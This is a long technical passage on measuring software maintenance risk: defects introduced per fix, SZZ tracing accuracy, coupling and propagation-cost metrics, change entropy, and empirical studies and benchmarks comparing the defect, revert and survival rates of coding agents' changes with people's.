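The correction multiplies the count by precision divided by recall. A tracer with equal precision and recall therefore gives about the right total, even if both are mediocre, because its false positives offset its misses. The F1 score doesn't show whether they offset each other. The last column of the table shows how many commits each method returned for every true introducing commit.

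| Method | Fixes tested | Source | Precision | Recall | Returned per true commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ | Linux kernel | Lyu and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| AgentSZZ | Linux kernel | Lyu and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Basic SZZ | Apache projects | Lyu and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.44 | 1.73 |
| AgentSZZ | Apache projects | Lyu and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Basic SZZ | Java projects | Kondo and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.66 | 2.35 |
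| Claude Code | Java projects | Kondo and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.78 | 1.01 |

If the true b is 0.17, basic SZZ would give an uncorrected estimate of about 0.40 on projects like those Java ones, and AgentSZZ would give about 0.11 on projects like Apache's. So two studies of equally good code could report figures that differ by a factor of nearly four because they used different tracers.

Published precision and recall may not hold for the team's own code, and they are especially doubtful here because they measure a tracer's performance on introducing commits of every kind, while the team cares only about those that were fixes. When an agent names the wrong commit, it often names a later one that touched the same feature, frequently a previous attempt at a repair. In one of the Java cases, Claude Code identified an incomplete fix as the source of a defect that was actually introduced by a commit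 removing a necessary setting. If such mistakes are common, precision on fixes is lower than the published figure and the corrected b is too high.

The team should therefore read a random sample of the 180 flagged changes itself. If it reads 50 and judges that 30 of them introduced a defect, its estimate of precision is 0.6, with a margin of about 0.14 either way. With recall held at 0.7, b then lies between roughly 0.13 and 0.21, which is precise enough to show that the code is far from break-even. If b were near 0.9, a similar relative error would leave the team unable to tell which side of break-even the code is on. Recall is harder to check because the team has to find the origins of a sample of defects without the tracer, for instance by running tests on older versions.

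The sample also shows how many defects were introduced, on average, by each fix that introduced any, which is 1.1 in the example. To count them, the reader has to separate new defects from failed repairs. Suppose a developer changes the reminder rule, the reminders still go out late, and a second developer changes the same line again. SZZ will blame the first fix, although it only failed to remove the old defect. That failure belongs in the reliability models' p, the probability that a fix works, rather than in b.

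A commit can also fix one defect and introduce another. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues studied cases in which the fix for one regression accidentally introduces the next. The team should count each such commit as both a fix and a change that introduced a defect.

### Defects that nobody has found yet

A fix made last month may have introduced a defect that nobody will notice until next year. Risse and Böhme describe three kernel repairs from 2025 whose defects dated from 2020, 2022 and 2025, and Lyu and colleagues describe one that went back four years. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate the average delay, but they show that six months of history is not enough to count every defect.

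To see how much this matters, suppose that b is really 0.17, so that 1,000 fixes introduce 170 defects. Suppose also that developers find and repair half of the remaining hidden defects each year. (The rate is invented, and a real one would probably slow down with time, since the easy defects surface early.)

| Fixes in the sample | Defects found | Apparent b |
|---|---|---|
| All made three years ago | 149 | 0.15 |
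| All made one year ago | 85 | 0.09 |
| All made six months ago | 50 | 0.05 |
| Spread evenly over the past six months | 26 | 0.03 |

The last row describes a team that looks at the past six months of its repository. The average fix is only three months old, so the team sees about a sixth of the defects. Perfect tracing wouldn't find the rest, because tracing starts from repairs, and nobody has written those yet. Defects that users have reported but developers haven't fixed are missing for the same reason.

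This bias is largest for code written by agents, because most of it is new. Suppose agents' fixes have a true b of 0.34, twice that of the people they work with, but an apparent b of 0.10 after six months. A team that compares this with 0.15 for people's fixes from three years ago would wrongly conclude that the agents are a third less risky.

A fair comparison follows every fix for the same length of time. To compare fixes by agents and by people over six months, a team leaves out fixes less than six months old and ignores defects found more than six months after the fix. Both defect rates will still be too low, but by the same proportion if defects from the two sources take equally long to surface. That is uncertain, because defects in unreviewed code may stay hidden longer, and a company that has agents searching for defects may find those from both sources sooner.

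Leaving out recent fixes wastes data when there are few old ones. The team can instead calculate the defect rate for each age range and add the rates. Suppose it has 1,000 fixes that are at least three months old, and these produced 20 defects in their first three months. Of these, 600 are at least six months old and produced another 9 defects between their third and sixth months. The estimate for the first six months is 20/1,000 + 9/600, or 0.035. Dividing all 29 defects by 1,000 would give only 0.029, because 400 of the fixes are less than six months old and may still produce defects in that period. The method can't estimate defects beyond the age of the oldest fix, so a project that has used agents for a year has no evidence about defects that take two years to appear.

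### Measured rates for changes made by people

Purushothaman and Perry studied ten years of changes to one part of Lucent Technologies' telephone exchange software. That part had nearly two million lines of code and 72,258 recorded changes to files. They treated a change as wrong if a later bug fix altered the same lines. This method is close to SZZ and, like SZZ, misses any damage outside the changed lines.

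"Toward Understanding the Rhetoric of Small Source Code Changes" tested an unnamed industry expert's claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong. It found that under 4% of them introduced an error, compared with nearly 50% of changes of more than 500 lines. Adding a single line introduced an error about 2% of the time, and modifying one nearly 5%. The paper suggests that the company's careful code inspection might explain the low rate for one-line changes. When developers are compared, a group that submits much larger changes will have a higher error rate per change even if its members are just as careful.

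Purushothaman and Perry also state that nearly 40% of bug fixes introduced further bugs. The 40% is the share of bug fixes among later changes to lines that an earlier fix had altered. A fix whose lines nobody touched again isn't counted, so 40% is probably too high for fixes as a whole. Some of the later changes must also have been second attempts to fix the same defect.

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) gives a better measure of how often repairs go wrong. The study sampled fixes for defects that had surfaced after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of these fixes were incorrect and had affected users. For concurrency defects, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another, 39% of fixes were incorrect. In 27% of the incorrect fixes, the developer had never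 worked on the files before. This fits Brooks's explanation that repairs go wrong because the repairer doesn't know the system.

These figures are the shares of fixes that were bad. If every bad fix introduced exactly one new defect, b would be about 0.15 to 0.24, but a fix can be bad without introducing any. For example, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, call a security fix incomplete if it leaves some of the original defects, repairs them badly, or introduces new ones, and only the last of these adds to b. But b could also be higher than this range, because one bad fix can introduce several defects and the operating-system study gives only a lower bound on the share of bad fixes.

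The published figure closest to b comes from Capers Jones, a software quality consultant quoted in the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011). He put the share of repairs that contain a new defect at roughly 7%, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. This percentage leaves out repairs that merely fail, but it counts a repair with three new defects only once. The post doesn't explain how Jones arrived at the numbers, so they deserve less weight than those from the operating-system study.

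These sources suggest a b between 0.07 and 0.25 for people's fixes in established software. Brooks's range of 20 to 50 per cent starts near the top of this one. At 0.25, each original defect eventually takes 1.33 fixes on average, so people maintaining ordinary code have been far from break-even. Estimating how much agents' fixes differ from people's requires studies that compare the two.

In 2000, Mockus and Weiss tried to predict the risk of individual changes, which an average over past fixes can't show. As Purushothaman and Perry summarise the paper, the probability that a change causes a failure rises with the number of lines it adds and the number of subsystems it touches. New features were riskier than fixes, mainly because fixes are smaller. A reviewer can easily count the added lines, but how many subsystems a change ought to touch depends on how the parts of the program are coupled.

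## Measuring coupling and how far a change spreads

A developer about to edit a function needs to know which other parts of the program will also need edits. Coupling measures are meant to estimate this, either from which modules use which or from the record of past changes. All of them are easy to compute, and several companies sell tools that turn them into a score with a warning level. If defects became much more common above some score, a team could restructure its code before reaching it, so whether such a threshold exists matters more than which measure is used.

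### Dependencies in the code

The best-known measure is coupling between objects, which Chidamber and Kemerer defined in the early 1990s. It applies to classes, units of code that bundle data with the functions that work on it. Two classes are coupled if a function in one uses a function or data belonging to the other, and a class's score is the number of other classes coupled to it.

Suppose the office program has six modules and we treat each as a class. The main program starts invoicing, accounts and records, which all use the date module. Invoicing also uses a module that sends email. Invoicing then scores 3, for its links to the main program, dates and email. The main program and the date module also score 3, accounts and records score 2 each, and email scores 1.

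Some tools count only the classes that a class uses, not the classes that use it. These tools give the date module a score of 0, even though a change to it can break three other modules. Scores from two tools are comparable only if both count dependencies in the same direction.

The coupling between objects metric also counts only direct dependencies. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin devised a measure called propagation cost that includes indirect ones. In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), they compared the structures of the Linux operating system and the Mozilla web browser, and followed Mozilla through a deliberate redesign.

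Propagation cost is the average share of a program that a change to one module could affect. The calculation starts from a matrix with a row and a column for each module and a 1 wherever the row's module uses the column's module. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the number of two-step routes between each pair of modules. For example, the main program reaches the date module by three such routes, through invoicing, accounts and records. Further multiplications give the number of longer routes. *Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014) adds up the results for every length, puts a 1 on the diagonal because a change always affects the module itself, and turns every positive number into 1. The share of cells that then contain a 1 is the propagation cost.

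```
                 before           after
                 M I A R D E      M I A R D E
Main program  M  1 1 1 1 1 1      1 1 1 1 1 1
Invoicing     I  0 1 0 0 1 1      1 1 1 1 1 1
Accounts      A  0 0 1 0 1 0      1 1 1 1 1 1
Records       R  0 0 0 1 1 0      1 1 1 1 1 1
Dates         D  0 0 0 0 1 0      1 1 1 1 1 1
Email         E  0 0 0 0 0 1      0 0 0 0 0 1
```

In the left-hand matrix, 15 of the 36 cells contain a 1, so the propagation cost is 42%. The right-hand matrix shows the program after a developer makes the date function look up the firm's country, which the main program stores. The date module and every module that uses it now depend on the main program and everything the main program uses. The number of 1s rises to 31 and the propagation cost to 86%, while average coupling between objects rises only from 2.3 to 2.7. If the developer had instead made the email module use the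 date module to date its messages, average coupling would have risen by the same amount, but the propagation cost would have risen only to 44%.

The difference is that the country lookup creates a loop in which five modules all depend on one another. Baldwin and colleagues call the largest such loop in a program its Core. In their non-random sample of 1,286 releases of 17 programs, most releases had one dominant loop. An early version of Mozilla and a large commercial system had similar average coupling between objects (5.39 and 4.86), but Mozilla's Core held 33% of its files, compared with 3.5% for the commercial system. A change to any of the 561 files in Mozilla's Core could in principle reach 1,009 files, about 60% of the browser.

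Propagation cost treats every dependency as equally likely to pass on a change, although the repair to the date function harmed the accounts module and didn't affect records. It also misses dependencies that don't appear in the code, such as the link to the American system that writes the personnel file. And it falls when a program gains unrelated modules. If the firm adds six modules with no links to any others, propagation cost drops from 86% to 26% (37 of 144 cells), though the old code is as hard to change as before. Neamtiu and colleagues' coupling figures fell in most programs for much the same reason.

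### Files that change together

Version histories can also reveal dependencies, by showing which files tend to change together. Suppose the firm's developers have changed the invoicing module in 50 commits and the template for the reminder letter in 20, and that 15 commits changed both. When somebody edits the template, the history suggests a 75% chance that invoicing needs an edit as well. When somebody edits invoicing, the chance that the template needs an edit is only 30%. This method works even if no code connects the two files, so it can also find links to configuration files, templates and documents.

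In the mid-2000s, Hassan and Holt tested how well such histories predict change propagation by replaying past changes to five large open-source systems. For each change, they took one edited function as known and used several rules to predict what else the developer had edited. Some rules used the calls and references in the code, and others used past changes or the position of functions within files. Hassan and Holt measured the precision and recall of each rule's predictions. History together with file layout predicted the other edits better than code dependencies alone. History on its own suggested too many functions, so Hassan and Holt kept only those that had changed often and recently with the known function.

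This kind of test treats the developer's commit as the right answer. The commit that repaired the date function did not change the accounts module, so a rule that correctly suggested editing accounts would be marked wrong. If developers repeatedly forget a necessary edit, the commit history also won't show future developers that it is needed. The method therefore predicts what developers usually do, which only approximates what a change requires.

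Oliva (2023) reaches a compatible conclusion in *Sobre a Conexão entre Dependências Estruturais e Mudanças no Software*, a thesis on how dependencies relate to change. Oliva finds that dependencies in the code do not seem to be the main factor in how changes spread, so editing tools should also draw on other information. Oliva still advises developers to keep coupling low.

The main difficulty with agent-written code is that its commit history may be short. A program written last month has few commits, and if each one is large, unrelated files will appear linked. In any program, a high co-change score for two files with no dependency between them is still worth checking, since it may point to an undocumented connection.

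### Scattered changes and entropy

Changes can also be risky because too many parts of a program change at once. Hassan, in *Predicting Faults Using the Complexity of Code Changes*, measures this scatter with entropy, a quantity from information theory. Let p₁ be the share of a period's changes that fell on the first file, p₂ the share that fell on the second, and so on. The entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

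If a program has four files and all the changes fall on one of them, H is 0. If they fall equally on all four, H is 2, the highest value possible for four files. In Hassan's example, the four files receive one, one, three and five of ten changes, so their shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and H is 1.69. Dividing H by the maximum gives 0.84, and this step allows comparison between programs with different numbers of files. In practice Hassan counts changed lines instead of changes and divides by the maximum for recently changed files, because including old files that nobody touches would make the changes look less scattered.

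A file's score is the sum of the entropies of all the periods in which somebody changed it, and the best-performing version gives less weight to older periods. Hassan tested the score on six open-source systems, four of them operating systems or databases written in C and two written in C++. The test used scores from each project's second and third years to predict how many faults developers would fix in each directory during the fourth and fifth. The time-weighted score reduced the prediction error by 18% to 42% compared with a simple count of past changes. Past faults predicted better than past changes did, but the score still reduced the error by 15% to 38% compared with past faults in four systems. In FreeBSD and Postgres, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

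Tangled code can produce both scattered changes and faults, so Hassan does not claim that the scatter causes the faults. He finds it plausible that the two are linked because developers cannot keep track of changes spread across a system and so work from an outdated understanding of it. It isn't clear how this applies to coding agents. An agent rereads the code in each session, so it has no earlier understanding to go out of date. The people who review its work do, and agents can change many more files in a week than people can.

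Hassan also left bug fixes out of the entropy calculation, partly because developers who fix a fault return to code they already know. That reason is hard to reconcile with Yin and colleagues' finding that many incorrect fixes came from developers who were new to the files. A team using entropy to judge maintenance by agents should probably include fixes, which Hassan allows.

### Code decay in a telephone exchange

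*Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 1999) is the most thorough early study of these questions. It uses the unusually complete history of telephone exchange software that was more than fifteen years old and had been worked on by over 10,000 developers. The paper defines code as decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, judged by the money or time a change takes or the quality of the result. Most of the analysis covers one subsystem with about 100 modules, 2,500 files and 130,000 recorded edits to files.

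The chance that a modification request, a piece of work assigned to a developer, touched more than one file fell while the subsystem was new, then climbed from under 2% in 1989 to over 5% in 1996. Eick and colleagues also drew maps that placed modules close together if they often changed in the same request. The 1988 map shows two separate groups of modules. A measure of the distance between them fell from 6.4 to 3.8 within a year and reached 3.6 by 1996, when no separate groups were visible. New features apparently needed edits on both sides of a boundary the original designers had meant to keep.

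Both trends fit the idea of decay, but Eick and colleagues acknowledge that the subsystem's growth could explain part of them. One of the groups also switched from making developers responsible for modules to making them responsible for features, which meant editing whatever modules a feature required. That might well increase the number of files per change even if the program's structure stayed the same. Even in 1996, about 95% of requests touched a single file. Requests were much smaller than today's pull requests, so this share can't be compared with the high share of agent-started pull requests that change several files.

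The model that best predicted where faults would turn up over the next two years used only past changes. Each change to a module counted towards its prediction according to

e^(−0.75 × age in years) × log(lines added + lines deleted)

A change made a year ago therefore counts about half as much as the same change made today, and a change made three years ago about a tenth as much. Because of the logarithm, ten changes of 100 lines add nearly seven times as much to the prediction as one change of 1,000 lines. If this pattern holds for agents, a module that agents edit often in small steps should produce many faults, even if each edit looks harmless. This is an extrapolation, because Eick and colleagues studied only changes made by people.

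Once the fault model included past changes, nothing else that Eick and colleagues tried improved it, including module size, the number of developers who had worked on a module, and the standard complexity metrics, which tracked size almost perfectly in this software. The number of other modules that changed at the same time, which is the most visible symptom of decay, didn't help either. Eick and colleagues suspect that the size of changes hides the effect of their spread, because changes that touch more files are usually larger. The number of files did help to predict how many hours a feature would take, but they had hours for only 54 features, and the model explained 38% of the variation.

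A model that predicts the number of future faults does not directly measure how safe a module is to edit. It predicts close to zero faults for a module that nobody has touched for ten years, however dangerous the next edit may be. A decision about a single change needs a prediction based on the outcomes of earlier changes, as in the estimate of b.

Eick and colleagues found no sign of dramatic, widespread decay either. Developers could still add features to the system after fifteen years.

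### Whether defects jump above some score

A tool that warns about coupling needs a limit at which to warn. One way to choose it is to measure a large collection of programs and use a percentile, so that the tool flags, say, the most coupled tenth of classes. Baldwin and colleagues similarly chose their limits to suit their own sample. They classify a program as having a dominant Core if its largest loop holds more than 6% of the files and is at least one and a half times as large as the next largest. Limits like these identify unusual code but don't show that it is risky. A tenth of the classes in the collection will exceed a 90th-percentile limit even if every class is excellent.

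The alternative is to derive the limit from defects. Suppose a team fits a curve to its records and finds that the chance p that a class contains a fault depends on its coupling x as follows (the numbers are invented):

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3 + 0.15x

A team that accepts a 20% chance of a fault can solve for coupling and get a limit of 10.8, while accepting only 10% lowers the limit to 5.4. The risk rises smoothly, from 18% at a coupling of 10 to 21% at 11 and 23% at 12. So even a limit derived from real defect data can reflect only how much risk the team tolerates.

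Some researchers expected a real jump. They reasoned that programmers can hold only a limited amount in short-term memory, so a class should be easy to understand up to some level of complexity and much harder beyond it. Benlarbi, El Emam and colleagues tested this in 2000 on two telecommunications systems written in C++. For several of Chidamber and Kemerer's measures, they compared two models of which classes had faults that led to failures in use. In the first, the risk rises with the score from the beginning, as in the formula above. In the second it stays level until the score reaches a threshold t and only then starts to rise:

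ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (x − t) if x is above t, and a otherwise

Here a and b are fitted constants, and b is unrelated to defects per fix. The fitting procedure tries different values of t and keeps the best one. If a threshold exists, the second model should fit clearly better than the first, but it did not for any measure in either system.

Results from two systems can't rule out a threshold in others, and the memory theory is about people. An agent is instead limited by how much text the harness can send to the model at once, and failures might increase sharply when the code relevant to a change no longer fits. That limit would depend on the model and the harness rather than the code, so it would change with new versions of either.

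Class size is a larger problem for coupling scores. A long class has more lines that could contain a mistake, and it also tends to use more other classes. The invented figures below describe 200 classes in which coupling has no effect on faults.

| Classes | Low coupling | Of these, faulty | High coupling | Of these, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Long | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
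| All | 100 | 16 (16%) | 100 | 34 (34%) |

In the last row alone, high coupling appears to double the risk. El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues found this pattern in 2001 in a large C++ telecommunications framework. The object-oriented measures were associated with faults, as earlier studies had reported, but none of them was after the researchers adjusted for class size.

Adjusting for length may remove some of the real effect of coupling, because a heavily coupled class may need extra code to deal with all its neighbours. The result is good evidence that a team learns little more from a coupling score than from a count of lines, but weaker evidence that coupling does no harm. In the telephone exchange, even the count of lines added nothing once the record of changes was available.

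Nobody has established a coupling score that marks a turning point as b = 1 does for fixes. A team can still treat a rising propagation cost as a reason to look for a new loop in its code. But a score of 40 when the tool's recommended limit is 30 is no reason to conclude that the code has become unsafe to modify.

### Code Health and coding agents

CodeScene's *CodeHealth as a Prerequisite and Compass for Coding Agents* presents evidence about coding agents and Code Health, a score the company sells. The score runs from 1 to 10, and CodeScene calibrated it to match engineers' opinions of how maintainable code is. A file rated 10 has no code smells, which are features such as overlong functions that often signal trouble.

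CodeScene's researchers asked several language models to make Python solutions to programming-competition problems more maintainable, then ran tests to check whether the programs still worked. With every model, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 running in Claude Code, files that started with a higher maintainability rating passed the tests more often.

This supports the company's claim that agents handle healthy code better, but only for a narrow kind of work. A competition solution is a short, standalone program, so an agent that changes it can't break other modules. Restructuring also differs from fixing a defect, which requires the agent to work out what the code should have done. The size problem may apply here too, since longer solutions have more places to go wrong and more room for smells. Two further questions are whether static metrics predict trouble in code that agents wrote themselves,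 and how such scores erode over many agent changes.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave Claude Code access to the rating while it worked. It removed every smell from 52% of the files, compared with 5.7% without the rating, and more than 90% of the files reached the range that the company considers friendly to people and AI, compared with 24.1%. About 95% of the files still passed their tests. Because the researchers judged the result by the same rating the agent was trying to improve, the experiment shows that an agent can raise the score, but not that the next change to those files would be safer.

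The company also reports that healthy code has on average one-fifteenth as many defects as unhealthy code and lets developers add features twice as fast. These are associations in company codebases, and files with low ratings are likely to be longer and to change more often. Unless a comparison adjusts for length and frequency of change, it can't show how much of the difference comes from the code's health.

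### Edits that agents miss in other repositories

Coupling between repositories is a harder test for an agent than a single file, because the tests in one repository may pass while the other stops working. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is an automatically scored benchmark built from 171 real changes that needed edits in more than one repository. One change involved two programs that handle web logins. When a user's session was renewed, several cookies were merged into one line of the reply and the login failed. To fix this, the first program had to keep the cookies as a list, and the second had to send each one separately.

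To make sure each task required all of its edits, Chen and colleagues applied the original developers' changes in every combination. For two repositories this gives four versions of the code, and the tests had to fail in all but the one with both changes. The researchers then ran five models in the same simple harness. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, completed 58.5% of the tasks, and the others completed between 44% and 53%.

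Chen and colleagues read the failed runs and gave each one a main cause. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the most common was inconsistency between repositories, such as two sides expecting different data formats. It caused 44.2% of the model's failures, or about 18% of all its tasks. It also caused 41.2% of failures for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 40.7% for GLM-5.3 Flash and 29.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These failures include both incorrect edits and missing edits. The agents received exactly the repositories that needed work, so CrossSWE doesn't measure how often an agent overlooks a repository altogether.

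Coordination may also be a smaller part of the difficulty than the failure counts suggest. When Chen and colleagues split the two-repository tasks so that only one side needed a change, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 64.6% of the halves. If success on the two halves were independent, it would have solved both in only about 42% of the tasks. It completed 58.5% of the joint tasks, so either the two halves of a task must have tended to be similarly hard, or work on one half helped with the other.

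*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring missed edits. Its 120 tasks also need changes in at least two repositories, but most of the workspaces contain up to 20 other repositories, and the agent has to decide which ones to change. Wang and colleagues sorted the failed runs by cause, and one category covers runs in which the agent didn't recognise that a repository needed a change. The table converts that category into a share of all tasks, and its last column gives the share of repositories in which the tests caught a regression.

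| Model and harness | Tasks solved | Tasks with an overlooked repository | Repositories with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Codex CLI | 42.5% | 22% | 9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 37.5% | 13% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 35.0% | 17% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Code | 32.5% | 21% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 26.7% | 23% | 15% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 20.0% | 24% | 16% |
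| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 10.8% | 33% | 4% |

Agents therefore overlooked a necessary repository in roughly one in eight tasks at best and one in three at worst. Gemini caused the fewest regressions, largely because it often investigated at length and then changed nothing, so a low regression rate is meaningful only alongside the number of tasks completed. GPT-5.6-sol overlooked repositories about equally often in both harnesses, but in Codex CLI it solved ten percentage points more tasks and caused fewer regressions.

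In one case the monitoring company Sentry wanted the same feature in its Go, Python and Ruby libraries, but the agent added it only to the Go library. Those libraries don't use one another, so a dependency matrix would show no link between them, and their propagation cost would be as low as possible. A fifth of the tasks similarly involved several repositories that must behave alike. A record of past changes might reveal such links if developers had updated the libraries together before.

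Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6-sol separately in each repository with the same instructions. It completed 60% of the repositories that it had left untouched and failed in the joint run, but only 9% of those that it had edited and got wrong. Separate runs used about three times as many requests to the model and solved slightly fewer tasks, 36% against 40%, because new features often needed information from the other repository. So agents can often make an edit that they overlooked once somebody directs them to the right repository, but an edit that they attempted and got wrong is much harder to recover. A list of repositories that have changed together in the past would be easy to add to their instructions.

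## Comparing agent-written and human-written changes in real repositories

When people fix established software, each fix introduces about 0.07 to 0.25 new defects. To find out whether agents do better or worse, several research groups have followed merged changes in repositories where both agents and people work. These studies are observational. Developers chose which tasks to give agents and which agent changes to merge, and both choices affect the results.

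Several of the studies also use the same dataset, AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code, and Devin) opened on GitHub up to the end of July 2025. Two studies that use AIDev don't independently confirm each other, and both describe agents that are now more than a year old.

### Tracing defects back to agents' changes

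In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests from popular Python projects with 2,275 merged human ones from the same projects and periods. They ran SZZ, the line-tracing method, on later bug fixes to count the pull requests that contained at least one bug-introducing commit. When they divided each project's time with agents into four equal periods, a smaller share of agent pull requests than human ones introduced bugs in every period. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and it was small even then.

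The study's SZZ tool has a published precision of 0.39 and recall of 0.67, and errors that affect both groups alike make a difference look smaller. For example, suppose that 15% of agents' pull requests and 10% of people's introduce a defect, and that the tool flags 67% of the defective pull requests and 15% of the others. It would then flag about 23% of agents' pull requests and 20% of people's, so a defect rate that is actually 50% higher for agents would appear only 13% higher. The study can therefore rule out a very large difference between agents and people, but not a moderate one.

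Agents' share of bug-introducing pull requests also fell between the second and third periods. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers had learned to check agents' work, or that the agents had improved. But they stopped collecting data in November 2025, so defects in the later pull requests had less time to surface, and some decline would have appeared even without either change.

Khosravani and Mockus, whose census covers 180 million repositories, used a rougher version of SZZ. For each bug fix by a person, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. They divided the share of fixes that followed an agent's commit by the agent's share of all commits in the project. For example, an agent that made 20% of a project's commits but only 6.6% of the commits just before a fix would have a ratio of 0.33. They found a ratio of 0.33 for Claude Code, and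 0.38 and 0.56 for the open-source agents OpenHands and Aider.

Taken at face value, these ratios mean agents introduce far fewer defects than their share of the work would predict. Khosravani and Mockus call the ratios the weakest of their quality measures, because their archive lacks between 15% and 46% of the later commits, so the commit that seems to precede a fix often isn't the one that did. The ratios also count only fixes by people, so they miss many of the defects agents introduce if agents repair much of their own work.

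Reverts, commits that undo an earlier change, are easier to identify. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, against 1.6% of people's commits in the same projects. The figures were 0.17% and 0.90% for Aider, but 1.38% and 1.03% for OpenHands. Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reverted Codex's pull requests at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times the human rate, while the other three agents' rates were indistinguishable from the human rate. Agents therefore differ too much for a single revert rate to mean much. A low rate suggests that severe failures are rare, but it is weak evidence about b because teams repair most defects without reverting the whole change.

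### Fixes that follow a merge

*Who Finishes the Job?* looks directly for later fixes to problems that merged pull requests introduced. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett started with 6,774 merged agent pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars and 5,044 merged human ones in the same projects. For each, they looked for a later pull request labelled as a fix that was merged within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. They then used a language model to judge whether the later change repaired something the earlier one had introduced. One of the researchers checked a sample of the fixes the model had confirmed and found that 90% were correct.

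Among agent pull requests with a full 30 days of data, 22.9% had a later fix that touched the same file, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. A team that counted every later fix to the same file would overestimate its rate of confirmed fixes about fivefold.

In the period covering both groups, 3.68% of agents' merges needed a confirmed fix (74 of 2,012), compared with 2.34% of people's (95 of 4,063). Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes arrived within a week of the merge. The true rates are higher for both groups, because the method misses repairs that took longer than 30 days, were made in a different file or were part of a pull request with another label.

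The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes, and people opened 27.4%. This undermines the favourable SZZ ratios from the census, which count only people's fixes. Some of the fixes are also hard to interpret, because an agent that returns two days later may be finishing a task it left unfinished. The difference between unfinished work and a new defect doesn't matter to a user who meets the problem, but b includes only new defects.

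Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, studied 182 projects in which both agents and people were active. They traced every line added between May 2025 and May 2026 until a later commit changed or deleted it. They sorted those later commits by purpose and calculated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an event happens in two groups. A ratio of 1.5 means that at any given age, an agent's line is 50% more likely to undergo the event than a person's line.

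The agent-to-human ratio for all changes combined was 1.11, which is indistinguishable from 1. For bug fixes it was 1.51, with an interval from 1.06 to 2.16. Six months after the merge, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The totals were similar because agents' code got more bug fixes but fewer changes for formatting, releases and build settings. An automatic scanner also gave agents' changes 1.51 times as many high-severity security warnings per line, though such scanners raise false alarms.

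Bug fixes also change harmless lines, like the renamed variable in the reminder example, and this method counts those too, which inflates the rates for both agents and people. This would distort the ratio only if fixes to agents' code contain more unrelated tidying, which nobody has measured.

### How long agents' lines last

Some commentators worry that agent-written code is disposable, merged quickly and rewritten soon after. The worry goes back to GitClear, a code analytics company, which examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. It reported that churn, the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks, rose as AI coding assistants spread. This vendor figure describes a trend over time and doesn't compare AI-written lines with human-written ones.

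In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 agent- and human-written lines from 2,794 merged AIDev pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. With every pull request weighted equally, developers had changed 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of people's by then, and the hazard ratio was 0.83. Within the first two weeks, the window GitClear uses, the ratio was 1.01. The agents' advantage came from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's lines lasted about as long as people's. With every line weighted equally, a few huge pull requests dominated, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

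The study does not support the idea that agents' code is disposable. But a line can survive because it works, because nobody uses it, or because people are afraid to change it. Long survival is therefore weak evidence that code is safe to modify, and if the code survives because people are afraid to change it, that is evidence of the opposite.

Huang and others, cited by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, found that agents' pull requests contained more redundant code than people's and that reviewers seldom objected to it. Copied code makes repairs less reliable because a developer who corrects one copy of the date function leaves the fault in the others. In the reliability models, this lowers p, the chance that a fix works, even if b stays the same.

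### Review and the health of whole projects

Xia and Miller also asked why agents' code fared worse in some projects than in others. For each of 177 projects, they calculated how quickly later commits changed agents' lines relative to people's, and compared this ratio with six characteristics of the project. Only the share of pull requests merged without any review was statistically significant. The ratio was about 6% higher for each additional ten percentage points in that share, so a project that merges 60% of its pull requests unreviewed would have a ratio about a third higher than one where that share is 10%.

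This is the best available evidence on review and maintenance after merging, but it is limited. The ratio covers every later change, including new features, so it doesn't show that unreviewed code has more defects. The interval for the effect almost includes zero, and the six characteristics together explain only 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller write that weak testing was also associated with a higher ratio, but in their estimates the ratio was higher where tests made up more of the changed files, though not significantly so. Projects that skip review probably differ in other ways too, such as how experienced their maintainers are.

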